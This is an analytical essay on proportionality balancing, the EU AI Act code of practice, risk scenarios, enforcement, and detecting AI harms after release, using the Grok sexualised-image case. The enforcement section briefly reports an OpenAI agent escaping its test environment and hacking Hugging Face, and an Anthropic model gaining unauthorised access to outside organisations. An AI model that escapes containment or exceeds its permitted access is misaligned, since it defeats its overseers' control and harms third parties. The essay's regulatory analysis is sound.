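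Alexy can represent an absolute right by giving it an infinite abstract weight. This is consistent, but the formula then has no effect on the outcome, because someone has already decided that the right must take priority. For other rights, he relies on scores that double with each grade. On a finer scale of nine grades, from 1 to 256, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar butt would score 256/1. This doubling makes the most serious interferences very hard, but not impossible, to justify.

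Novelli and colleagues' scores have no infinite value, so an assessor using them would need to check before scoring whether absolute rights or the core of other rights are affected. The objection is also still strong against adding up harms and benefits across a population. If enough people gained slightly shorter trials, their total benefit could outweigh one defendant's extra years in prison.

### No common measure

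The American judge Antonin Scalia compared the balancing of constitutional values to asking "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Alexy replies that a court compares how important the values are from the point of view of the constitution, rather than comparing the values directly, and that a scale such as light, moderate and serious is enough for this. People may assign different grades while still answering the same question.

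Petersen (2013), in *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, finds a gap in this answer. A common point of view may allow a judge to say that one interference is more serious than another, but multiplication and division require knowing how many times more serious it is. Alexy himself denies that courts can measure this and regards the numbers as an illustration. Petersen warns that if someone calculates with them anyway, the choice of scale can determine the result.

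If both principles have the same abstract weight and the facts on both sides are equally reliable, the result exceeds 1 whenever the interference with the first principle has the higher grade, whatever numbers represent the grades. Alexy's simplest cases, including *Titanic*, meet these conditions. When abstract weights differ, the choice of numbers can change the outcome. On the scale 1, 2, 4, a serious interference with a principle of light weight and a moderate interference with a principle of moderate weight are in stalemate, because (4 × 1)/(2 × 2) = 1. On the scale 1, 2, 3, the result is 0.75 and the second principle takes precedence. Novelli and colleagues' upper limit of 4 has a similar problem, because it depends entirely on the scores they have chosen.

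The legal scholar Christoph Engel, whose work Petersen discusses, tries to avoid the need for a common unit by dividing each gain or loss by the largest one possible. A court then compares percentages. In terms of Scalia's comparison, a measure would pass if it made the line 20% longer and the rock only 10% lighter. Petersen objects that this method implicitly gives both values equal weight. He also doubts that anyone could tell whether a mocking film restricts freedom of religion by 30, 40 or 50%.

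Novelli and colleagues assume that values have a common measure, but add that an assessor can do without numbers. They refer to the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor, who compares options by *Pareto superiority*: one option is better than another if it is at least as good for every value and better for at least one. In the benefits office, removing names before using the chatbot protects privacy and makes the summaries no worse, so an assessor can judge it better than leaving the names in without deciding how much privacy is worth.

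This method cannot settle the dispute over the reoffending tool, because the ban is better for defendants and the alternative may be better for public safety. It is roughly equivalent to Alexy's suitability and necessity tests. According to Petersen, the Canadian Supreme Court relies mainly on tests of this kind and rarely on the final balancing stage. An assessor could likewise use them to eliminate the worse options before weighing the rest.

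Regulators still have to make the remaining choices. Gasiola and colleagues point out that somebody has to classify AI systems by risk unless all of them are to be treated the same. This is a good reason to grade harms, but it doesn't follow that the grades can be multiplied.

### How precise are the numbers?

In *Proportionality*, the legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis calls the method "a misguided quest for precision and objectivity". According to Alexy, Tsakyrakis also accuses its supporters of pretending that it needs no moral reasoning. Alexy replies that each number stands for a statement, such as "the interference with free expression is serious", which only moral and legal argument can justify. He cites a judgment in which the German court spent ten pages on the seriousness of a single interference.

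This reply works better for courts than for risk assessment. Novelli and colleagues assign all the scores in their example within a few sentences and give no reasons for the individual numbers. That is understandable in an illustration, but a provider with hundreds of scenarios would be tempted to leave out the reasons too. It could not defend its scores by appealing to the authority of the courts, since German judges do not put numbers into a formula. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* even argues that Alexy's theory poorly explains the cases where the Constitutional Court strikes down a law.

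Another question is who should choose the numbers. Petersen describes the objection that balancing means deciding what kind of society people want, and that elected legislators should do this. He replies that legislators often neglect minorities, so courts need a way to check them. A company that scores its own system is not accountable to voters and lacks a judge's independence. Novelli and colleagues propose that the Commission set the abstract weights, but a national authority or the company would still grade the interference in each scenario.

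## Scenario duties for model providers under the EU code of practice

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models already assess their own models' risks under an EU code of practice. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. It sets out how these companies can fulfil their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, and one step is writing scenarios.

Thirteen independent experts drafted the voluntary code in consultation with more than 1,400 participants, according to the European Commission's questions and answers. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" required for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of a model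 below this threshold normally has no duty to write scenarios.

### From a list of risks to a decision

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, divide the assessment into numbered measures:

| Measure | What the provider must do | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Identify | Find the model's systemic risks and add four fixed ones | Which other risks are systemic |
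| 2.2 Write scenarios | Develop scenarios for each identified risk | How many, and in how much detail |
| 3.1 Gather information | Look for evidence that does not depend on the model | Where to look, from web searches to interviews with vulnerable groups |
| 3.2 Evaluate | Test the model, partly with open-ended tests | Which tests suit the risk |
| 3.3 Model | Work out how the model could lead to harm, building on the scenarios | The modelling technique |
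| 3.4 Estimate | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Whether to use numbers, a matrix or words |
| 4.1 Decide | Compare each risk, and the overall risk, with acceptance criteria | The criteria |

The provider must complete this sequence at least once before it puts a model on the market. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the sequence from risk identification.

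Measure 2.2, a single sentence, requires scenarios to be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. The glossary defines a systemic risk scenario as one in which a systemic risk "might materialise", which is close to circular. Neither passage requires the provider to name a user, a group of victims or a right.

Suppose a provider finds that its new model can identify the author of an anonymous post by comparing its style with texts that people have published under their own names. The provider could write this scenario:

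*Somebody uses the model to identify anonymous critics.*

Or it could write this one:

*A health ministry gives the model 5,000 posts from an anonymous nurses' forum, together with its staff's emails. The model names 40 nurses, six of them wrongly. The ministry does not renew their contracts, and other nurses stop posting.*

The second description is much more useful to an assessor. It shows that the model endangers free expression as well as data protection, and that a nurse who never posted anything can lose her job. The provider can also use it to design a test that measures how often the model names the wrong person. But a provider that wrote only the first description could still argue that it had given an appropriate level of detail.

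There is good reason not to fix the number of scenarios, because providers required to write ten for each risk would probably write three good ones and seven variations. Measure 3.3 also requires risk modelling that is at least state of the art and builds on the scenarios, which is difficult if they contain no sequence of events. The AI Office, which supervises these providers, could therefore object to scenarios that are too vague to model. Requiring minimum content would help the office more than requiring a minimum number. For example, every scenario about a right could be required to identify the user, the use, the people harmed and the right concerned.

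Scenarios also affect how thoroughly the provider has to assess its next model. A provider may class a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one if, among other conditions, it does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not raise the risk. If it qualifies, the provider does not have to give independent evaluators free access to it after release. This gives providers a reason to keep their scenarios vague. A scenario in which somebody uses the model to identify anonymous critics would fit both models, but if it specified 5,000 posts, it would no longer fit a new model that could handle five million.

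### Tests, estimates and euros

Two of the measures could help to find effects that nobody foresaw. Providers can consult communities and interview members of the public about a model's effects, but this is only one of eight suggested ways to gather information, which also include web searches. Providers must also run open-ended tests for "unexpected behaviours", but these tests are part of analysing a risk that the provider has already identified. Testers looking for unexpected behaviour in cyberattacks, for example, are unlikely to notice that the model drops qualifications from benefit claims.

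The code lets providers express their estimates in almost any form. A provider can call a risk "moderate" or "critical", place it in a matrix, or give ranges of numbers. This suits harm to rights, which assessors can often only rank. However, the code does not define the grades, so one company may call a risk "moderate" that another would call "critical". Its example of a quantitative matrix combines a percentage with damage in euros. A provider could use that format for a ransomware attack but would have nothing sensible to enter for the nurses who stopped posting.

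### How a risk to rights enters the assessment

A risk can enter the assessment by two routes. Every provider has to assess four "specified" risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*, such as making it much easier for an attacker to develop a weapon.
- *Loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
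- *Harmful manipulation*, which distorts the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The definition of harmful manipulation mentions that manipulative capabilities could undermine fundamental rights, "including exploitation based on protected characteristics". It would therefore cover a scenario in which a chatbot persuades members of a minority not to vote, but not the letting agent's shortlist, because nobody is trying to change what the applicants believe.

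All other risks to rights must come in through the second route, which has three stages. The provider first lists risks that *could* be systemic. Appendix 1.1 gives five types of risk to start from, including "risks to fundamental rights". It also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including risks to freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy and the protection of personal data, as well as risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The provider then examines the nature and sources of each risk on its list. Finally, it decides which of them are systemic and develops scenarios only for those.

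Most risks to rights are likely to be excluded at the second stage. Appendix 1.2 turns the conditions in the Act's definition of systemic risk into three "essential characteristics", one of which is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider could argue that discrimination against tenants is not specific to them, because older models discriminate too. The benefits claimant's case is even weaker, because her risk falls as capabilities improve if better models omit fewer qualifications. The same reasoning could even exclude non-consensual intimate images, which Appendix 1.1 mentions by name, because people can make them with small models.

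But a provider could also read the appendix as treating the benefits officer's over-reliance as specific to advanced capabilities, since people may rely on a model precisely because it is so capable. The officer would have checked a less capable chatbot's summaries, but she stops reading the files when the summaries are almost always right. On this reading, the over-reliance also spreads to every office that trusts the model.

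The appendix partly supports this reading. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes discriminatory bias, a lack of reliable performance, the number of people who use the model, and capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". When in doubt, signatories must interpret the appendix in good faith, in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. Since both readings can be held in good faith, two providers with similar models could reach opposite conclusions without either clearly breaking the code.

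### Acceptance criteria for rights

For each identified risk, the provider normally defines *systemic risk tiers*. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. A tier for biological weapons might begin when a model can guide a novice through a certain laboratory procedure. The provider must also leave a safety margin, since its tests may have underestimated the model's capabilities or somebody may bypass the safeguards.

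Tiers suit some risks to rights. In the nurses' case, the provider could start a tier at the point where the model picks the right author out of 1,000 candidates half the time. Tiers suit discrimination less well, because bias is a tendency and not an ability, and a more capable model can be less biased. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk that is not one of the four specified risks, the code lets the provider choose "other appropriate" criteria. For instance, the provider could swap the surnames in 10,000 test applications and delay the release if the shortlist changes in more than 20 of them.

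A provider uses such a criterion only to decide whether the model is good enough to release. A court would find a violation in one unjustified exclusion because of a surname, even if the other 9,999 applications were treated fairly. Samwald and colleagues do not tell providers to apply a proportionality test, which would be difficult for a model without a particular use. A finding that a risk is "acceptable" under the code therefore does not mean that the resulting interferences are lawful.

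The provider must justify its decision in a *Model Report*, which it sends to the AI Office before release. In the report, the provider must explain why the risks are acceptable, state its assumptions about the model's use, and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This last requirement resembles the defeasible reasoning of Ferrigno and colleagues because it lets the AI Office see which conclusions fail when circumstances change.

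### The dispute over the third draft

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, limited the compulsory list to the present four risks and placed risks to fundamental rights on a second list, which critics regarded as optional.

The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital-rights organisation, and other civil society groups objected to this change. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act also protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They argued that the change would make assessing risks to rights and democracy voluntary, although the legislators had agreed that it should be compulsory.

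The definition of systemic risk partly supports the drafters' choice of a short compulsory list, since discrimination by computer is much older than the most advanced models. Other rules also protect rights, including data-protection law, anti-discrimination law and the Act's own requirements for high-risk systems. A short list also gives a small regulator definite items to check.

The critics could cite the same definition, because it mentions fundamental rights alongside public health and security. Other laws also leave gaps. The high-risk rules do not apply yet and omit tenant selection. An applicant who never learns about the letting agent's chatbot is also unlikely to sue under anti-discrimination law.

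In the final text, Samwald and colleagues justify the four specified risks by the nature and sources of systemic risks and by "international approaches", citing Recital 110 of the Act for the latter. This is a weak argument for leaving out rights. The recital mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also harmful bias and discrimination, and harm to privacy that threatens human rights. Following it closely would have given the drafters reason to specify at least one more risk.

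Because of the critics, signatories now have to draw on the examples about rights when they compile their lists, and have to describe in the Model Report how they identified risks of these types. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination, but it may decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk and write no scenario for it.

### Who signed, and what they have published

According to Kroet (2025), the Commission counted 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to the page, xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 21 are small companies whose models are probably not powerful enough for that chapter to apply. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, and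 neither is Meta. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Several signatories have published frameworks for managing severe risks. None of the three 2025 frameworks below contains a threshold for discrimination, privacy or fair procedure, or a scenario in which someone loses a home or a benefit or is denied a fair trial.

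- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in that version, three months before the code made harmful manipulation a compulsory subject.
- xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, concentrates on malicious use and loss of control.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, comes closest to rights, because it includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. This threshold concerns models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

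This is weak evidence about how signatories apply the code. OpenAI's framework is older than the code, and all three companies were mainly describing how they deal with catastrophes. They may also have unpublished scenarios about rights. Signatories send the full framework and Model Report to the AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public therefore cannot tell whether a provider considered discrimination and rejected it for good reasons or mentioned it only briefly.

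Companies test for bias, but usually outside these frameworks. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reports results from the Bias Benchmark for QA. Some of its questions describe two people without saying which of them did something, and the model should answer that it cannot tell. This test can reveal prejudice, but it has no acceptance criterion, so no particular score would have stopped the release. It also doesn't test how a model assesses rental applications for a letting agent, and a model that answers the benchmark's questions correctly may still rate one applicant's prose above another's.

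### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The Commission treated the first year as a period of cooperation. If a signatory did not fully carry out its commitments straight away, the AI Office assumed that it was acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now demand information, evaluate models and order providers to take particular measures. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

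The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announces these powers, lists "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four specified risks as an example of the large-scale harm that providers have to address. The code does not guarantee that providers will address such threats, since a provider can decide that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. The announcement suggests that the AI Office might question such a decision.

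The AI Office has had different priorities so far. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that, according to Virkkunen, the main questions were how providers prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said some providers did not receive the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

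In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. She said the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). Two incidents during the summer explain this emphasis. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report.

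The incidents also raise a legal question, because both models were being tested at the time. Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, the Act's research exemption covers testing. Signatories of the code have committed to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including its development before release. But the code is not supposed to add duties to those in the Act, so if the lawyers are right, the AI Office may be unable to enforce this commitment. Scenarios about tenants or benefits claimants would be less affected, since they concern models that people already use.

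The office also has limited resources. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the office. The panel contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments. On 23 November, the panel discussed its first areas of work, which the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists as evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and "socio-technical risks", risks ranging from chemical to nuclear, and loss of control. Discrimination might fit under socio-technical risks, but fundamental rights are not listed separately.

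They do have an advocate in another advisory body, the AI Act Advisory Forum, which elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera as one of its two chairs on 16 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). She is deputy director of CDT Europe, which had criticised the third draft.

In October, the Commission also published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of Commitment 8, which requires providers to decide who is responsible for each systemic risk. The study distinguishes four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Commitment 8 makes the decision under Measure 2.1 more important, because a provider that recognises discrimination as a systemic risk has to put someone in charge of it and give that person staff, money and computing power. If the provider does not recognise discrimination as a systemic risk,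 the code does not require it to put anyone in charge.

A similar study of Measure 2.2 could settle what an "appropriate" scenario has to contain. Even without one, the AI Office could find out how providers deal with rights by comparing their Model Reports, each of which has to describe how the provider identified its systemic risks. If one company recognised discrimination as a systemic risk and another rejected it for a similar model, the office could ask the second for its reasons.

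## Finding harms after release and revising the assessment

The letting agent's shortlist and the benefits officer's summaries would probably not appear in any scenario a provider writes before release. People have to notice such uses later and tell someone who can change the assessment. The code of practice and the AI Act contain several rules for this, most of which apply to providers.

### Monitoring and incident reports

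Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on systemic risk, requires providers to monitor their models after release. They can collect feedback from users, offer anonymous reporting channels, talk to affected groups, search public forums for patterns of use, and analyse logs in ways that protect privacy. They must normally also give independent evaluators free access, including access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. Providers usually may not hold back the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

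This monitoring is part of analysing the systemic risks that a provider has already identified. If the provider has decided that discrimination is not one of them, Measure 3.5 does not require it to look for discrimination.

Commitment 9, on serious incidents, is broader because it doesn't limit reports to risks the provider has identified. Signatories review police and media reports, social media, research and incident databases, and tell users and customers how to report a problem. If their model directly or indirectly led to a serious incident, they report it to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They have 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU law that protects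 fundamental rights. The first report covers the harm, the victims and the chain of events. A final report analysing the causes is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

A risk to rights that the provider overlooked could enter the assessment this way, since providers have to consider past incidents when they list possible systemic risks. But the 15 days begin only when the provider learns that its model was involved. An interference with a right also counts only if somebody broke a law that protects that right. To find out whether the letting agent broke such a law, the provider would have to know how she used the chatbot's list and why she turned the other applicants down.

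### When to redo the assessment

Three documents have to be kept up to date, on different schedules:

| Document | Who revises it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | Provider of a model with systemic risk | When its reasons for accepting the risks may no longer hold, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Safety framework | Provider of a model with systemic risk | After a review every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
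| FRIA | Deployer of certain high-risk systems | When the deployer considers any part of it out of date |

A provider has to update its Model Report if, for example, the model's capabilities have changed materially, people are using it in materially different ways, or a serious incident or near miss has occurred with the model or a similar one. The provider then repeats the assessment from risk identification onwards, except for any parts that are still appropriate. If the provider is changing the model, it has to finish the assessment before releasing the change.

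For general-purpose AI, the most useful of these triggers is a change in use, because it can apply before anyone is harmed. If a provider sees in its logs that letting agents have started using the model to rank tenants, it could reassess the model before an applicant misses out on a flat. However, the provider judges whether the change is "material", and it could easily dismiss a few thousand conversations about tenants among ten million a day. The trigger for incidents with similar models should let providers learn from their competitors' mistakes, but competitors send their reports to the authorities, so a provider may have to rely on the press to find out about incidents.

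Deployers have even more discretion. Article 27 of the AI Act sets no fixed interval for updating a FRIA, and the duty is not yet in force. Suppose the benefits office has written in its FRIA for a summarising tool that officers read every file. If a survey then finds that most of them read only the summaries, the office has to update the section on human oversight, but Article 27 does not require it to do the survey.

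### Who sees what

A provider can often see what people ask its chatbot and what it answers, but seldom what happens next. A deployer sees the consequences, but only where it operates. The letting agent could compare her shortlists with the applications and discover that applicants with foreign surnames are rarely shortlisted, but she would learn nothing about other agencies. The benefits office would notice a successful appeal, but might record it as an officer's mistake. The claimant knows that she has lost her money, but not that a chatbot shortened her claim.

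These people have enough information between them for an incident report, but none of them could write one alone. The office could help by recording in each file whether an officer used AI. An appeal panel that noticed the missing words "on a good day" could then trace the omission to the chatbot, and the office could tell the provider.

People also need to know about the AI before they can complain about it. Under the 2024 text of Article 26, deployers must tell people when a high-risk system from Annex III is used to make or help make decisions about them. This duty is one of the postponed rules, and it would not help the letting agent's applicants, because Annex III does not include tenant selection.

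### The Grok images

The best-documented recent case of harm from a general-purpose system involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which also owned the social network X at the time. Users can ask Grok's public account on X to alter a photo, and it posts the result publicly, so outsiders could see both the use and its results.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report for the *New York Times* that in late December 2025 users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photos, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture by Grok of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted over 4.4 million in the nine days starting on 31 December.

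The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation that studies online abuse, estimated separately how many of the images were sexualised:

| | *New York Times* | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| People counted | Women | Women, men and children |
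| Share of images that were sexualised | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million, including more than 23,000 of children |

The figure for children comes from 101 images in the sample. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 18,000 and 28,000. The Center included pictures of people in swimwear, and neither study established whether the people shown had agreed, so neither estimate is a count of images made without consent. But even at the lowest plausible figures, the scale of abuse was very large.

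On 8 January, X restricted image creation by Grok's account to paying users. About a week later, it announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", and said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that deleting a post did not remove the image from its direct web address. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

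### What X had assessed

The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. As heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* explains, it relied instead on Grok's close link to X, which falls under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Under this law, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*, platforms that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month must assess the systemic risks that arise from their service "and its related systems", or from the way people use it. These risks include illegal content, negative effects on fundamental rights, gender-based violence and harm to children. The DSA does not require a risk to be specific to the most advanced AI capabilities, so a platform cannot dismiss discrimination on the grounds that older models discriminate too.

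Platforms repeat this assessment every year and before they introduce a feature that could critically affect their risks. The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether X sent the Commission a separate risk report before adding them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

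X's annual reports suggest that the answer to the first question may be no. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three reports mentions Grok as a possible risk. In one, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

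Leaving Grok out of the assessment matters more than the low rating. A regulator can challenge a rating by asking for the evidence behind it, but if a company leaves a chatbot out, there is no scenario to challenge. The same problem could arise for ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026, as Peers notes. OpenAI therefore has to assess ChatGPT's risks under the DSA, but it could argue that ranking forty tenants has nothing to do with search.

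The Commission's case was still unfinished when Vergnolle described it in early December 2026. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. X is already challenging a €120 million fine in court over other matters, such as its blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

The British regulator Ofcom has also been investigating X since 12 January. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that the investigation covers, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records no finding on this question as of 14 October. But the inquiry uncovered a separate fault that let some accounts open pornography without an age check, and X corrected it. Digital Watch's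 *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images because British law does not cover that kind of generation.

The AI Act's new ban on such images took effect on 2 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament had by then warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

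### Foreseeable, but not prevented

This kind of harm was easy to foresee. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* calls it "a well-documented and widely discussed risk". Conger and colleagues report that one forum for fake sexual videos of real people hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. The code of practice, whose safety chapter xAI signed, mentioned non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material in July 2025. According to IT-Online, the Commission asked X questions about Grok on 19 September, more than three months before the craze.

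The speed was harder to predict. Few assessors would have written a scenario in which the company's owner posts a joke and the number of images rises fourteenfold. But they did not need to predict that rise, because an image editor that undresses strangers on request and publishes the results needs the same safeguards even at a tenth of that volume.

It is less clear what the companies themselves expected. X's published reports contain no sign that it foresaw the harm. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, so xAI may not have looked very hard. That would explain the failure but not excuse it, because the risk was obvious enough to foresee.

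After the first few days, nobody had to predict the harm. xAI had developed the model and owned the platform, so it could see the requests, the images and the victims' complaints. X still took until 8 January to restrict access and about another week to announce a ban on images of real people in revealing clothing. Better monitoring would have made little difference, because the companies already had the information and were slow to act on it.

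Assessing a risk every year does not guarantee action either. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. According to its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified this risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. The case does not concern general-purpose AI, and Meta can still contest the findings. If the findings are confirmed, Meta, unlike X, will have had the relevant scenario and still done too little about it.

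### Harm that builds up

Cumulative harm is harder to detect than either of these. The problem described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* is a "rabbit hole effect", in which video recommendations lead people further and further into one kind of content. Each video may do little harm on its own, as with the social media posts that Gasiola and colleagues discuss.

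TikTok's feed is not general-purpose AI either, and no regulator appears to have made a similar finding about a chatbot. This may be partly because cumulative harm from a chatbot is often spread across several organisations. TikTok chooses the whole sequence of videos, so a regulator can ask it for the records. But if ten letting agencies use the same model and all reject the same applicant, each agency has a record only of its own refusal.

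Only the applicant experiences all ten. A tenants' association could therefore ask a few hundred people to keep a list of their applications, then check whether the same people are turned down everywhere. The association could notice the pattern without access to any model, but it would need the agencies' help to find the cause.

### How many harms are never reported?

Nobody appears to have measured what proportion of AI's harms to rights appear in incident reports. The Grok case gives some idea of what the records leave out. Researchers could estimate the number of images Grok's account posted publicly because an analytics company had collected the posts. They had no such data on images people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

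Even a well-known harm can look small in a database. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026) describes some 3 million images in a single entry, so a count of entries would give them the same weight as a warehouse robot puncturing a can of bear spray. The AI-generated summary also presents the Center's estimates as facts, omitting their uncertainty.

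If two organisations collect reports separately, researchers can use the overlap to estimate how many cases both have missed:

total number of cases ≈ (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both lists

Suppose a tenants' association has recorded 60 cases of discrimination by AI and a public equality body has recorded 40, with 12 on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. The two lists contain 88 different cases, so an estimated 112, or 56%, are on neither list. This method works only if people on one list are no more likely than others to be on the second. But someone who complains to one organization will often complain to the other, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

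Applicants who never learn about the chatbot can't be on either list, so an authority has to look for harms of this kind itself, for example by sending letting agents pairs of applications that differ only in the surname.

### Does somebody have to be harmed first?

When a provider learns from incidents, it learns from harm that victims have already suffered. Unlike participants in a drug trial, the women and children in the photos never agreed to take part. This is hardest to justify when the provider could have found the problem by testing. xAI could have found out whether Grok would undress people on request by using a few photos of adults who had agreed to help.

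For harms that are harder to test, the code suggests *staged release*. The provider first gives access to vetted users, then expands it gradually as monitoring results come in, and does not immediately let the public download the model. This can greatly reduce the number of victims. In the Center's sample, about 0.5% of images were sexualised images of children. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 images would produce about five, with a less than 1% chance of producing none, so xAI could have stopped after about five such images instead of an estimated 23,000.

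This calculation assumes that the people in the trial behave like the public, but vetted users probably would not have done so before the craze began. A stage also has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. The benefits claimant might need months to win her appeal, and by then the provider could have released the model to everyone. Staged release is also poorly suited to detecting cumulative effects, because some appear only when the model is widely used. While only one letting agency in ten uses the model, an applicant rejected there can still apply to the other nine.

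Another reply is to be cautious before the evidence is complete. The code invokes the precautionary principle for risks on which scientific data is missing or poor. Under the code, providers should also consider how quickly people are adopting their models. A provider could reasonably assume that some officials will use a popular chatbot for benefit claims, even without a record of this. But when caution delays a system, people go without its benefits in the meantime.

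It would make sense to be most cautious about harms that surface slowly or are hard to reverse. A provider cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and X could not delete copies of images that users had already saved. By contrast, if a chatbot gives an applicant the wrong opening hours for a letting agency, she will find out the same day and can go back the next day.

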